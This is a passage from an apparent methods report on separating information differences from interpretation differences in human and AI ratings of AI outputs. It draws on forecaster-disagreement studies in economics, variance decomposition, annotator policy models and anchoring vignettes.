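| What all raters have | What their disagreement mainly reflects |
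|---|---|
| The prompt only | Priors, criteria and general knowledge |
| The answer as well | Also knowledge of the subject, and how raters weigh what they read |
| The answer's sources as well | How raters weigh the sources, but no longer who looked them up |
| Logs of the AI system's searches and commands as well | How raters weigh its methods, but no longer their guesses about what it did |
| The known outcome as well | Criteria and noise |

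At the first step, raters haven't seen the answer, so they can't have private evidence about it. This makes the step cleaner in one way than a long-range forecast, where a forecaster may have private information that fades only gradually. Raters may still know different things about the topic or the AI system, so the objection in *Disagreement Is Far* applies here too.

Log odds make the later steps easier to interpret. Suppose one rater starts at −1.4 and another at 0. If both give each new piece of evidence the same weight, they will stay 1.4 apart at every later step. If the gap grows to 2.4 when they see the sources, and neither had seen them before, the weights they give the sources differ by 1 point, apart from noise.

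In probabilities, the same raters would start at 0.20 and 0.50. Evidence that adds 4 to both raters' log odds would move them to 0.93 and 0.98, so the difference in their priors could seem to have disappeared.

The full ladder is still a proposal, but Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke tried something close to its lower steps in *Context Does Matter* (2024). Crowdworkers judged replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They saw none of the earlier conversation, part of it or all of it. Their agreement on whether the reply was relevant, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.53 with none of the conversation to 0.61 with part of it and 0.70 with all of it. Agreement on whether the reply was useful rose from 0.64 to 0.68, then fell to 0.56.

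Raters judging usefulness also saw the user's next message, which partly reveals the outcome because it often shows whether the user liked the suggestion. Siro and colleagues think this is why the raters agreed fairly well without any earlier context. With only 40 replies and three raters for each, some of the differences may be due to chance.

Raters who saw no earlier conversation also gave more favourable ratings, probably because they had no evidence that anything was wrong. Some of the agreement on the lower steps may therefore be shared leniency.

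A clearer prompt can help raters at every step, because they no longer have to guess what the user wanted. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) added details about what the user wanted to vague prompts, and agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points among people and 3 to 10 among AI judges.

Giving raters more evidence helps only if they can find what matters in it. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested an AI judge on agents that operate software by looking at the screen. The judge agreed with people on 58% to 72% of labels when it got the raw screenshots, and on 89% to 97% when it got evidence already extracted from them. *AgentHorizon* (2026) likewise concludes that judging a long task depends on both selecting the relevant evidence and working out what it implies, and warns against assuming that more tools will make judges more accurate.

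Extraction can also lose evidence. In one case in *EVIDENT*, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted text left out the relevant visual details. In another, a person and one AI judge accepted an answer based on search results, while two other AI judges required the agent to have checked the city's own alerts page. This disagreement seems to be about criteria, and more screenshots probably would not have settled it.

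Before comparing two groups of raters, a developer should check that both saw the same evidence. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), the AI judge sees the prompt, the agent's output and a log of what changed, but not the steps the agent took. A person who had read those steps might disagree with the judge because they knew more. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) avoided this problem by giving three human experts the same information as the AI judge.

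### Strict raters who stay strict

Patton and Timmermann's check on ranks is easier to apply to ratings, because it doesn't require a known outcome. A developer could randomly split the items into two batches, find the strictest third of raters on the first batch, and count how many of them are also in the strictest third on the second. If strictness were only noise, about a third of them would be in the strictest third again.

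Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found large and fairly stable differences in strictness among 12 AI judges marking student essays. On 977 Portuguese essays, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions for 11 of the judges, about 95% of pairs of judges stayed in the same order of strictness, compared with 78% in a similar test on English essays. All the judges had the same essays and instructions, so a stable order suggests that they applied different criteria or thresholds, though they may also have learned different things in training.

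A judge's strictness may change with a new model version or scoring procedure. In Sunkavalli's study, moving to a newer version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) found that changing the scoring procedure shifted four AI raters' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100, enough that their ranks under one procedure poorly predicted their ranks under the other.

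A rater may be consistently strict because of the evidence she has rather than how she interprets it. Ana, who looked up the citation in the medical answer, may look up every citation. She would then find more errors than Ben in every batch and seem stricter only because she has more information. The ladder could separate the two explanations. If Ana is strict when raters see only the answer but not when everyone also has the sources, her strictness came from what she looked up. If she stays strict when everyone has the sources, she probably has a different prior, criterion or threshold, or gives the evidence more weight.

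Comparing raters' average strictness also doesn't reveal disagreements about particular items. Sunkavalli corrected each judge's overall strictness using a sample of human-scored essays. This removed the constant difference, but the judges still disagreed about individual essays. Two raters with the same average can still weigh a failed test or a rude remark very differently.

### When there is no final answer

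Unlike forecasts, many ratings can never be checked against an outcome. For example, no later event will settle how blunt an answer should be, so raters may still disagree at the step with the most evidence without any of them being wrong.

Forecasters also get evidence in the order it becomes available, while a developer has to choose the order in which raters see it. If the sources and the logs reveal the same mistake, whichever raters see first will seem to have the larger effect. Unlike news about this month's economy, a rater's private evidence about an answer keeps its value over time. A fake citation is still fake two years later, so the developer has to control who sees that evidence.

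Sometimes the outcome is known only long after the rating. A user may not know for months whether advice about a career or an investment was good. *RLHS* (2025) proposes using an AI model to simulate what would happen next and asking people for feedback after they see the result. It argues mathematically that training on this kind of hindsight feedback generally produces a system that serves people better than training on feedback based on their own predictions. But a simulated outcome is still a prediction, so raters who trust the simulation to different degrees may disagree about it as they would about any other evidence.

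## Estimating the split from ratings already collected

Most developers who want to know why their raters disagree already have thousands of ratings and would rather not run a new experiment. Economists have used two approaches to estimate the causes of disagreement from existing data. In the first, they compare people who use the same method of analysis with people who use different methods. In the second, they follow the same people over many forecasts and look for habits in how each one forecasts. Both approaches rely on assumptions in place of an experiment, and the results can depend heavily on those assumptions.

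### Comparing investors who use the same approach

StockTwits is a social network where investors post short messages about shares and can mark each message as bullish (they expect the price to rise) or bearish (they expect it to fall). When they join, users say how they invest, for example as *fundamental* investors, who study a company's earnings and finances, or *technical* investors, who look for patterns in its share price.

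In *Why Don't We Agree?* (2020), Cookson and Niessner used these labels to separate the two causes of disagreement. They assumed that investors with the same approach interpret news in the same way, so disagreement between them probably comes from different information. Disagreement between investors with different approaches is more likely to come from interpretation. They found that each cause accounted for about half of the overall disagreement.

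A 2016 draft of the paper gives the calculation in detail. It covers about 1.4 million messages that nearly 12,000 users posted about 100 companies. Software classified the messages that users had not marked, with an accuracy of about 83%. For each company and day, Cookson and Niessner counted a bullish message as 1 and a bearish one as −1, and calculated

disagreement = √(1 − average²).

This measure is 0 if all the messages agree and 1 if half are bullish and half are bearish. It averaged 0.467 among all investors but 0.244 among investors with the same approach. Cookson and Niessner attributed this 47.7% drop to the differences between approaches. Other versions of the calculation gave figures from 34.3% to 63.5%.

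Technical investors disagreed the most, at 0.340, and value investors, who look for shares that seem cheap, disagreed the least, at 0.124. Cookson and Niessner point out that there are many ways to be a technical investor. Two people who see different patterns in the same chart are interpreting it differently, but the method counts their disagreement as a difference in information because they belong to the same group. Cookson and Niessner acknowledge that some disagreement within groups probably comes from different models, so their method may understate the role of interpretation.

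### Does grouping people separate the two causes?

The method would also fail if one group got the news earlier than the others. Cookson and Niessner checked for this by looking at the days around companies' earnings announcements. Investors with every approach posted about half a standard deviation more on the day of the announcement, and messages from fundamental investors did not predict later messages from the rest. This is good evidence that no group got the news later than the others.

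But people can post at the same time without having read the same things. The words most typical of fundamental investors included "eps" (earnings per share) and "cash", while technical investors wrote about "charts". If a technical investor never opened the earnings report that a fundamental investor read, they have different evidence, and some of the disagreement between their groups comes from differences in information.

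People's opinions can also affect what they see. Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2023) found in *Echo Chambers* that bulls on the same network were five times as likely as bears to follow a user who was bullish about the same stock. Over 50 days, bulls saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than bears did. Two investors could therefore start with the same information, interpret it differently and soon have different information.

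The disagreement formula may also exaggerate the difference between approaches. On the median day, a company received only 10 messages. Suppose five groups post two messages each, and every message is a coin toss, regardless of the investor's approach. Disagreement would average 0.94 among all ten messages but only 0.5 within the groups, because two coin tosses match half the time. That is a 47% drop, even though approach made no difference. The true effect of small groups is probably smaller, because some companies received thousands of messages in a day, but it could explain part of the 47.7%.

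A developer who tries this on ratings can check for the problem by randomly shuffling the group labels among raters and repeating the calculation. Any drop that remains comes from the size of the groups. The developer would also do better to use the ordinary sample variance, which corrects for small groups. The split also depends on the scale. If disagreement about one company fell by about half, from 0.467 to 0.244, its variance would fall by 73%, so an even split on Cookson and Niessner's scale is not an even split of the variance.

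No standard measure exists for checking the result. *Disagreement of Disagreement* reports that the main proxies for investor disagreement are almost uncorrelated with one another. Two causes of equal size can also have different effects. Bhasin (2020), in a summary also titled *Why Don't We Agree?*, reports that disagreement within groups led to 2.5 to 4 times as much trading as disagreement between groups.

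### Which raters could form groups?

To use this method on ratings, a developer needs groups of raters who interpret evidence alike. The experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref are probably unsuitable, because the experts are likely to know more about the subject. A gap between the two groups would then reflect differences in both information and interpretation.

AI judges suit the method better because the developer controls their input. The developer can vary the evidence by giving copies of one model different documents, or vary mainly the interpretation by giving different models the same document. Different models may still differ in evidence because they learned different things in training.

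Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, tested one form of that last possibility. They had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of calls in which managers answered analysts' questions. The models scored qualities such as sentiment and political risk, using the same definitions and scales. Their training data ended at different dates, so some could have had more information than others about events surrounding the calls. If this explained their disagreement, models whose cutoff dates were further apart should have agreed less, but the study found no such relationship across the 21 pairs of models. OpenAI's and Mistral's models had the same cutoff date, but they agreed with each other no more than with Google's model, whose cutoff was 15 months later.

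This doesn't rule out other differences in what the models had learned, but one of the disagreements is clearly about criteria. On a call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed the effects of import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 because of this discussion. Alibaba's model, Qwen, also mentioned the tariffs in its explanation, but didn't count them as political risk and gave a score of 0.

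### Following the same forecasters over time

Instead of sorting people into groups, Ahn and Farmer (2025), in *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations*, estimated each person's habits. They used inflation forecasts from the American survey of professional forecasters between late 1991 and early 2025. They summarised each person's forecasts for the next ten years with two numbers: the level where inflation would eventually settle, and a slope describing how it would get there. They then split each number into three parts:

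personal belief + personal reaction × public news + remainder.

A forecaster's personal belief and reaction stay the same over the years. The public news is a single number for each quarter, the same for everyone. The remainder is what the first two parts don't explain for a given forecaster in a given quarter, and Ahn and Farmer interpret it as private information.

In the model, a forecaster whose reaction is twice the average gives new signals twice the average weight. These reactions varied widely, and for the long-run level, most were between 0 and 0.6.

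Private information accounted for about 60% of the disagreement over inflation one year ahead. For average inflation over a five-year period starting five years ahead, personal beliefs accounted for about 60%. Different reactions to public news contributed only about 10% and 7% on average, but their share rose sharply when the economy was in trouble:

| Quarter | Share from public news, short-range forecasts | Share from public news, long-range forecasts |
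|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2007, before the Great Recession | About 2% | About 2% |
| Second quarter of 2009, during the Great Recession | About 30% | About 70% |
| Second quarter of 2022, during the post-pandemic inflation surge | About 60% | About 30% |

During the pandemic, the share peaked at about 75% for one-year forecasts and 96% for long-range forecasts. Private information and fixed beliefs therefore caused most of the disagreement in calm times, but public news could become the main cause in a crisis, even though everyone could read it.

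A large shock magnifies existing differences among forecasters, just as differences in how raters weight new evidence matter most when that evidence is surprising. Ahn and Farmer suggest that forecasters may also pay more attention to public news in a crisis.

The forecasters may still agree about what kind of crisis it is. Morley, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Disagreement over the Nature of Macroeconomic Shocks*, looked at whether forecasters revised their inflation and growth forecasts in the same direction, which suggests a change in demand, or in opposite directions, which suggests a change in supply. In recessions, forecasters disagreed more about the numbers but less about which kind of shock was dominant. This fits the idea that they often agree on what has happened but differ in how strongly they react to it.

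### A version for ratings

The same idea gives a model of ratings:

rating(i, j) = a(i) + b(i) · f(j) + u(i, j)

Here i is the rater and j is the item, such as an AI system's answer. The term f(j) is how much more favourable the common evidence is for item j than for an average item. It might be 2 for an excellent answer and −2 for a terrible one. The score rater i gives an average item is a(i), the amount the score rises when f rises by 1 is b(i), and the remainder is u(i, j).

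Suppose that across raters the variance of a is 0.3, the variance of b is 0.2 and the variance of u is 0.5, and that the three are unrelated. The raters' disagreement about an item is then

variance = 0.3 + 0.2 × f² + 0.5.

| Strength of the common evidence (f) | Total variance | Variance from differing responses to it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 50% |

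Differing responses cause a fifth of the disagreement when f is 1 and half of it when f is 2, even though the raters have the same habits in both cases. A developer who reports a single percentage for the whole dataset would miss this.

a and b may be correlated. If lenient raters also react more strongly, and the covariance between a and b is 0.1, the total variance becomes 2.0 when f is 2 and 1.2 when f is −2, so the raters would disagree more about excellent answers than about terrible ones.

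To estimate the model, a developer needs several raters for each item and many items for each rater, but not every rater has to judge every item. A simple way to start is to pick one rater and average the other raters' scores on each item as a rough estimate of f. The developer can then plot the rater's scores against these averages and draw the best-fitting straight line. Its slope is b(i), its height at the average item is a(i), and the distance of each score from the line is u(i, j). Ahn and Farmer used a more careful version that estimates all the parts together.

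When each rater judges too few items, chance makes the slopes look more varied than they are. Ahn and Farmer kept only people who had made at least 12 forecasts. If each rater had judged 12 items, and f had a variance of 1 and contained no error, chance would add about 0.5 / 12 = 0.04 to the variance of the slopes, so the developer would see 0.24 instead of 0.2. With 50 items per rater, chance would add only 0.01.

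Short rating scales cause a different problem. If everyone gives an excellent answer 5 out of 5, differences in b disappear from the ratings just when they should be largest. Asking raters for probabilities and converting them to log odds helps.

Describing each item with a single number can also be misleading. Suppose one rater penalises long answers and another penalises factual errors. Neither reacts more strongly than the other overall, so much of their disagreement ends up in u. If the developer suspects that length matters, they can add each answer's length to the model, with a separate slope for each rater.

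Finally, a(i) reflects more than a rater's prior. Even an average item comes with evidence, so a(i) depends partly on how the rater weighs that evidence. A low a(i) can also reflect extra information, as with Ana, who looks up citations.

### What the remainder contains

In Ahn and Farmer's model, the remainder is private information. In ratings, it includes noise as well as private evidence, such as a rater's discovery that a cited study does not exist. It also includes unusual readings of particular items, as when a rater who normally reacts like everyone else is offended by one joke.

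Forecasts probably have the same problem. A forecaster who usually reacts to price figures as others do may decide that one jump in petrol prices will soon fade. This is an interpretation of public news, but it would count as private information because it differs from the forecaster's usual reaction. Ahn and Farmer's figure of 60% for private information may therefore be too high.

Many projects have records that can help split the remainder. If raters have scored some items twice without learning anything new in between, half the variance of the difference between a rater's two scores for the same item is noise, as in the proposed two-round study. Suppose this again comes to 0.4 / 2 = 0.2.

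Researchers can then use logs of what raters opened to separate private evidence from unusual readings. They compare the remainders of pairs of raters who judged the same item. Suppose the squared difference averages 1.0 for pairs who opened different documents and 0.7 for pairs who opened the same ones. Each average is twice the variance of the remainder, so the variance is 0.5 when raters have different evidence and 0.35 when they have the same evidence.

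| Part of the remainder | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | 0.5 − 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Unusual readings of particular items | 0.35 − 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Noise | 0.4 / 2 | 0.2 |

When f is 1 and the total variance is 1.0, private evidence causes 15% of the disagreement. A developer who attributed the whole remainder to private evidence would have estimated 50%.

Estimates based on the logs can overstate or understate the role of private evidence. Raters who choose to open the same documents may think alike in other ways, which would inflate the estimate. But a log doesn't record what raters already knew, so some private evidence will be mistaken for an unusual interpretation.

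### Dividing the variance among raters and items

Researchers in educational testing have long used a related method called *generalizability theory*. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) explains that older methods treat all measurement error as one quantity, while generalizability theory divides it among sources such as raters, tasks and combinations of the two. Researchers can then work out how many raters or tasks they need for a reliable score.

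In the simplest case, every rater scores every item once. The variance of the scores then has three parts. The *item* part is large if everyone scores some items higher than others, and the *rater* part is large if some raters are stricter than others. The rest is the *interaction*, which comes from raters scoring particular items higher or lower than expected from the rater's strictness and the item's average. With the variances used above, and a variance of 1 for f, the rater part is 0.3. The interaction is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, because it combines differences in b with everything in u.

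Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, applied the method to AI judges. Eleven models read transcripts of 189 interviews and estimated how each person had answered a standard depression questionnaire. Lin also varied the instructions, the answer format and whether the models read the interviewer's words. Each combination of model and settings counted as a separate rater, for a total of 880, and the variance analysis used 330 of them.

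| Source of variance in the depression scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between people that held across raters | 10.5% |
| Choice of model | 30.0% |
| Answer formats affecting some models differently from others | 15.8% |
| Models scoring particular people differently | 8.1% |

Lin added up every part of the variance that involved the person interviewed and got 31%, compared with 69% for the rater alone.

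Very little of this can be noise, because Lin read off the probability each model gave to each possible answer instead of having it write an answer, which can vary from one attempt to the next. Most of the variation occurred among models given the same words, so it counts mainly as interpretation under the definition used here. Some of it, though, had nothing to do with views about depression. Switching between a version of the questionnaire in which "A" meant "not at all" and one in which it meant "nearly every day" changed the share of people a model flagged as possibly depressed by a median of 21 percentage points.

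Lin's results also show how much disagreement can come from differences in strictness. Among raters that ranked people reasonably well, two raters drawn at random made different flagging decisions for 40% of the people. When Lin made similar raters flag the same number of people, their decisions still differed for 18%. As with Sunkavalli's essay judges, correcting for strictness would leave disagreement about individual cases.

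Boustanifar and Mansouri did a similar analysis of their transcripts. Averaged over 13 measures, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33.4% from some models giving higher scores than others, and 32.2% from the interaction between model and transcript. Each model scored each transcript only once per measure, so the interaction includes both noise and differences in how the models read particular transcripts. The models' disagreement about a call did not predict later disagreement among financial analysts, which suggests that their disagreement had more to do with the models than with ambiguity in what the managers said.

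The share from the transcripts varied widely around these averages, from task to task. It was 74% for sentiment but 13% for integrity. It was lowest, at 4%, for what looks like the most objective task, in which the models had to count specific terms such as names and dates and divide by the total number of words. This was partly because the models were bad at counting words. Some reported about a tenth of the true total, and one reported more than twice the true total. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true totals, the average correlation between models' rankings rose from 0.23 to 0.47. In an analysis of variance, a counting mistake that a model makes every time looks the same as a difference in interpretation, so it is worth reading some of the raters' explanations as well.

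### Why developers need to know who gave each rating

All of these methods require a record of which ratings came from the same person, but many preference datasets contain only anonymous choices between two answers. Suppose 75% of the votes on one pair go to answer A. Every rater might be unsure and choose A three times out of four, or three quarters of the raters might nearly always choose A while the rest nearly always choose B. The votes look the same in both cases, and collecting more anonymous votes doesn't help tell them apart.

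Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Their result covers *M-estimators*, methods that choose the model with the lowest average error over the data, including the usual ways of training reward models. Without information about the raters, no M-estimator is guaranteed to estimate correctly how much people's preferences vary, even with unlimited data.

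Two independent votes per person on the same pair are enough to distinguish unsure raters from firmly divided ones. If every rater were unsure, with a 75% chance of choosing A each time, 0.75² = 56% of them would choose A twice. If 75% firmly preferred A and the rest firmly preferred B, about 75% would choose A twice. Subtracting 0.75² from the share who chose A twice gives the variance in raters' chances of choosing A, which is 0 for the unsure raters and about 0.19 for the divided ones.

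Few people judge the same pair twice, and those who do may remember their first vote. Shirali and colleagues therefore propose training a model on different comparisons labelled by the same person. The model learns how a person's choices are related and can then predict how often someone would make the same choice if shown the same pair twice.

A developer can store a code for each rater instead of a name. These codes make it possible to distinguish lasting differences between raters from noise, but not to tell whether a lasting difference comes from information or interpretation. That requires a record of what the raters saw.

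### Why economists give the same disagreement different names

Lahiri and Sheng (2008) studied forecasts made between 24 months and a few weeks before the end of the forecast period. As the end approached, the share of disagreement they attributed to prior beliefs fell from nearly all to 30%, and the share they attributed to different interpretations of public information rose from almost nothing to 70%. Ahn and Farmer, by contrast, found that private information was the main cause of short-range disagreement, and that differing responses to public news usually contributed little.

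Ahn and Farmer say their findings align with earlier ones, including Lahiri and Sheng's. Both pairs of economists emphasise long-held beliefs when explaining disagreement in distant forecasts, but they label disagreement in short-range forecasts differently. Some of this difference may come from the data, because Lahiri and Sheng studied economic growth and included forecasts made much closer to the outcome, but the assumptions alone could produce it.

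Suppose two forecasters expect the same inflation rate and then see the same new figure. One raises their forecast by 0.5 points and the other by 0.1. The next time a similar figure comes out, they swap, and over the years their average reactions are the same. Two models explain the gaps in these same forecasts differently. Lahiri and Sheng's model has no private information, so it attributes the gaps to interpretation. Ahn and Farmer's model assumes that each person has a fixed reaction to public news. Because the two forecasters react equally on average, the gaps go into the remainder, which the model treats as private information.

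| Study | Main assumption | Counted as information | Counted as interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookson and Niessner | People with the same approach share a model | Disagreement within groups | Disagreement between groups |
| Lahiri and Sheng | All new information is public | Nothing | Different responses to the same news |
| Ahn and Farmer | Each person's reaction to public news stays the same | The remainder | Lasting differences in how strongly people react |
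| Giacomini and colleagues | Everyone who updates sees the same public information | Forecasts that are out of date | Different models of the public information |

Unlike Cookson and Niessner, Giacomini and colleagues and the other two pairs of economists treat prior beliefs as a separate cause.

Showing that people interpret the same news differently is easier than measuring how much of their disagreement this causes. *Differential Interpretation of Public Information* uses a statistical test of whether everyone interprets public information identically, and finds significant differences in interpretation among analysts forecasting company earnings. The test needs only existing forecasts, so something like it might work on ratings that raters revised after reading the same evidence.

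For ratings, the right label for the remainder depends on what information the raters could use. If they judged a short answer with no internet access, they had few ways to find private evidence. After removing noise and allowing for what raters already knew, it would be reasonable to follow Lahiri and Sheng and treat most of the remainder as interpretation. If the raters spent half an hour looking things up, Ahn and Farmer's label is more plausible. A developer with repeat ratings but no logs can't choose between the two with confidence. In the worked example with f at 1, that developer could say only that private evidence in the remainder caused between 0% and 30% of the disagreement.

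## Finding out how a rater interprets the evidence

When raters have the same evidence and still disagree by more than noise would explain, the cause could be their priors, evidence weights, criteria or thresholds. Each possibility suggests its own test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Ask for a probability before raters see the answer | The probabilities already differ |
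| Evidence weight | Give everyone one new fact and ask again | Their log odds move by different amounts |
| Criterion | Replace the question with narrower ones | Raters agree on the narrow questions but not on the broad one |
| Threshold | Ask for a probability as well as a label | Similar probabilities, different labels |

Yes-or-no labels can't separate the prior from the threshold. If two raters weigh the evidence alike, one with a prior of −1 and a threshold of 0 gives the same labels as one with a prior of 0 and a threshold of 1. But if a rater has labelled many texts, the labels can show which features affect their verdicts.

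### Learning a rater's rule from labels

Oesterling and colleagues find out how a rater interprets the evidence using *annotator policy models*. Each is a simple model that predicts whether a particular rater will call a text unsafe, based on the concepts in the text. All the models use the same list of concepts, so a developer can compare raters directly.

To make the list, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out safety-related words and phrases from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They then removed near-duplicates and grouped related items, for example putting "bullets" and "gunpowder" under "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Software then measured how similar each text was to each concept and marked the closest matches as present, about ten per text.

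They fitted two kinds of model to each rater's labels. One is a regression:

log odds of "unsafe" = constant + weights of the concepts present

No weight can be negative, so a concept can only make a text look less safe. The formula has the same form as this report's model of a single rating, with the prior and the threshold combined in the constant. Suppose the constant is −2 and a rater's weights are 1.5 for "weapon" and 2 for "instructions". A text that only mentions a weapon scores −0.5 and passes, while one that also gives instructions scores 1.5 and fails. The other kind of model is a list of rules, such as "unsafe if it mentions a weapon and gives instructions". A text fails if it matches any rule.

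Oesterling and colleagues first tried this on five AI judges labelling replies about drugs and weapons. On texts not used to fit the models, the models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of each judge's labels, and about 90% of the human labels that came with the dataset. On a second dataset, accuracy was 74% to 80%, but the rule lists identified only about half of the texts the judges had called unsafe.

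The models got 17% to 29% of the labels wrong, while pairs of judges disagreed on only 10% to 20% of the texts. A difference between two raters' models could therefore come from fitting error rather than from a difference between the raters.

Two further tests are more encouraging. In one, GPT-4o labelled texts while playing the roles of "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. The concepts that appeared only in Alice's model were all about drugs, and those only in Bob's were all about weapons. This was an easy case, because the difference was large and closely matched the concept list.

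In the other test, GPT-4o edited texts that a judge had called unsafe, removing or changing the concepts that the judge's policy model relied on. If those concepts mattered, the judge should now call the text safe. The judges changed many of their labels, and their new labels matched the models' predictions for more than half of the edited texts. But some edits just added a note that the text was fictional, so a changed label doesn't always show that the concept was responsible. A useful control would make similar edits to concepts the model ignores.

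### What the method found in human ratings

Oesterling and colleagues then turned to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Users often wrote harmful things in these conversations, but the raters' task was to judge whether the chatbot's response was safe. Safety experts had labelled the conversations too. By comparing each rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels, Oesterling and colleagues found three common differences:

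- Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot responded safely. They had probably misunderstood the task.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

The experts accepted the changes of subject and the follow-up questions, but the instructions didn't clearly cover either. These disagreements seem to come from different criteria, and a better rule might settle them.

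Ratings also differed between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted the Earth was flat, and the chatbot answered warmly, then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called the reply unsafe, and those with a high school education or less called it safe.

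Oesterling and colleagues present these as differences in values, though they don't claim that age or education causes them. The tea example could also reflect what people know about medicine, which would be a difference in information. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research in which raters' individual behaviour or moral values predicted safety labels better than demographic groups did. Different rules also don't always mean different behaviour, since some groups' distinctive rules just redescribed texts that both groups had called unsafe.

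### Are the concepts really facts?

Comparing raters in this way works only if the concept labels are neutral. Oesterling and colleagues want the labels to record what a text contains, such as a mention of a weapon, not whether the text is harmful. Any difference between two models should then come from how the raters weigh the same facts.

This is plausible for weapons but less so for DICES, which needed its own list. That list includes "kind and empathetic" and "manipulative or coordinated misinformation". A small AI model, Qwen3-4B, labelled the conversations to which each item applied. Deciding whether a reply is kind is already an interpretation. Suppose two raters both consider manipulation unsafe, but only one finds a reply manipulative. If Qwen labels the reply as manipulative, the other rater will appear not to mind manipulation.

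To check for this, a developer could have several people and a second AI model label a sample of the concepts, then drop any they often disagree on. Oesterling and colleagues recommend concepts that are specific and factual enough to be beyond dispute.

Policy models use only the text, so they can also make a difference in private evidence look like a difference in interpretation. For example, Ana looks up citations and objects only to studies that don't exist, but a model of her labels might give "cites a study" a high weight. It is therefore best to fit these models to ratings from people who had the same evidence. Even then, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, the models show what raters disagree about but not why.

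### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters' explanations can mention things that no concept list contains. But explanations take time to write, are hard to compare and may be wrong. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research from 1977 that found people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. People may instead come up with a plausible reason afterwards. Researchers have similar doubts about the reasoning that AI judges write out.

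In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had raters classify their own disagreements. Three people read Reddit comments in context. If they thought a comment implied something toxic, they answered questions about the implication, such as which person or group it was about and whether it concerned their behaviour. For 47 of the 499 English comments, the raters then looked at one another's answers, corrected their own errors and classified the remaining disagreements.

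Many of these differences were not real disagreements. For example, one comment about an earthquake in Turkey implied both that Turks had suffered harm and that President Erdoğan had behaved badly, and the raters described different implications. All three raters had originally given the same answer on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases in which different answers were all correct, no real disagreement remained on at least 72%.

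Most of the rest was what Schouten and colleagues call subjective, meaning that the raters understood the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid. Agreement on all the answers about a comment was much rarer, and a subjective or unresolved difference remained for 57% of the comments.

The raters had already agreed that these 47 comments had a toxic implication, so the exercise leaves out disagreements about whether a comment was toxic. Raters who can see each other's answers may also be polite about them, or justify answers that were mistakes.

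A developer can test a rater's stated reason by changing the output. If a rater says that an answer failed because it had no disclaimer, the developer can add one and later show the rater the new version, mixed in with other items. If the rater fails it again, the missing disclaimer was probably not the main reason. Developers can use policy models to find changes to try.

### Scoring the same invented cases

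Sometimes two raters have the same opinion of an answer but use the scale differently. Survey researchers address this with *anchoring vignettes*, which King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* for questions that people interpret in different ways. People rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate invented people in short descriptions.

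*Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a post on a Harvard blog, gives two examples from a health survey about mobility. Paul runs 20 km twice a week and plays soccer, while Mary jogs 4 km twice a week. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in how people rate Paul and Mary show differences in how they use the scale. Researchers can then adjust people's ratings of their own mobility to account for this. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide on King's website, explains that all measurement means comparing something with a standard, and that the vignettes provide one.

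The same idea could work for ratings of AI output. In an invented example, two raters score how serious an error is, from 0 (trivial) to 10 (dangerous). They score three short cases and then a real answer that leaves out a medicine's side effects.

| Error | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Misspells the name of a city | 1 | 4 |
| Gives the wrong year for a treaty | 3 | 6 |
| Recommends twice the safe dose of a drug | 7 | 10 |
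| The real answer | 4 | 5 |

A considers the error more serious than a wrong date, while B considers it less serious. B seems to take the error more seriously than A because B gave the real answer the higher score, but B's scores for the invented cases are all 3 points higher than A's, so a 5 from B is like a 2 from A.

The adjustment works only if both raters agree on how serious the invented errors are. If B thought the wrong year was worse than the overdose, the two would have different criteria or values, and no adjustment to the scale would fix that. The safest cases are ones that nearly everyone would rank in the same order, with several at each level so that one noisy score doesn't distort the result. For yes-or-no labels, a series of increasingly serious cases would show where each rater's threshold lies.

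Existing labels can sometimes distinguish a low threshold for adding a label from a different criterion. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied the GoEmotions dataset, in which 82 raters could choose several emotions for each text. Most raters chose about as many emotions as others did for the same texts, but one chose nearly two more per text on average, which suggests a low threshold. Even after Öhman and colleagues allowed for differences in how many emotions raters chose, raters differed over which similar emotions they combined. A rater might often choose joy and excitement together but keep anger and annoyance apart, which looks more like a difference in criteria. The paper calls such patterns signatures rather than causes, because labels alone can't show why a rater chose them.

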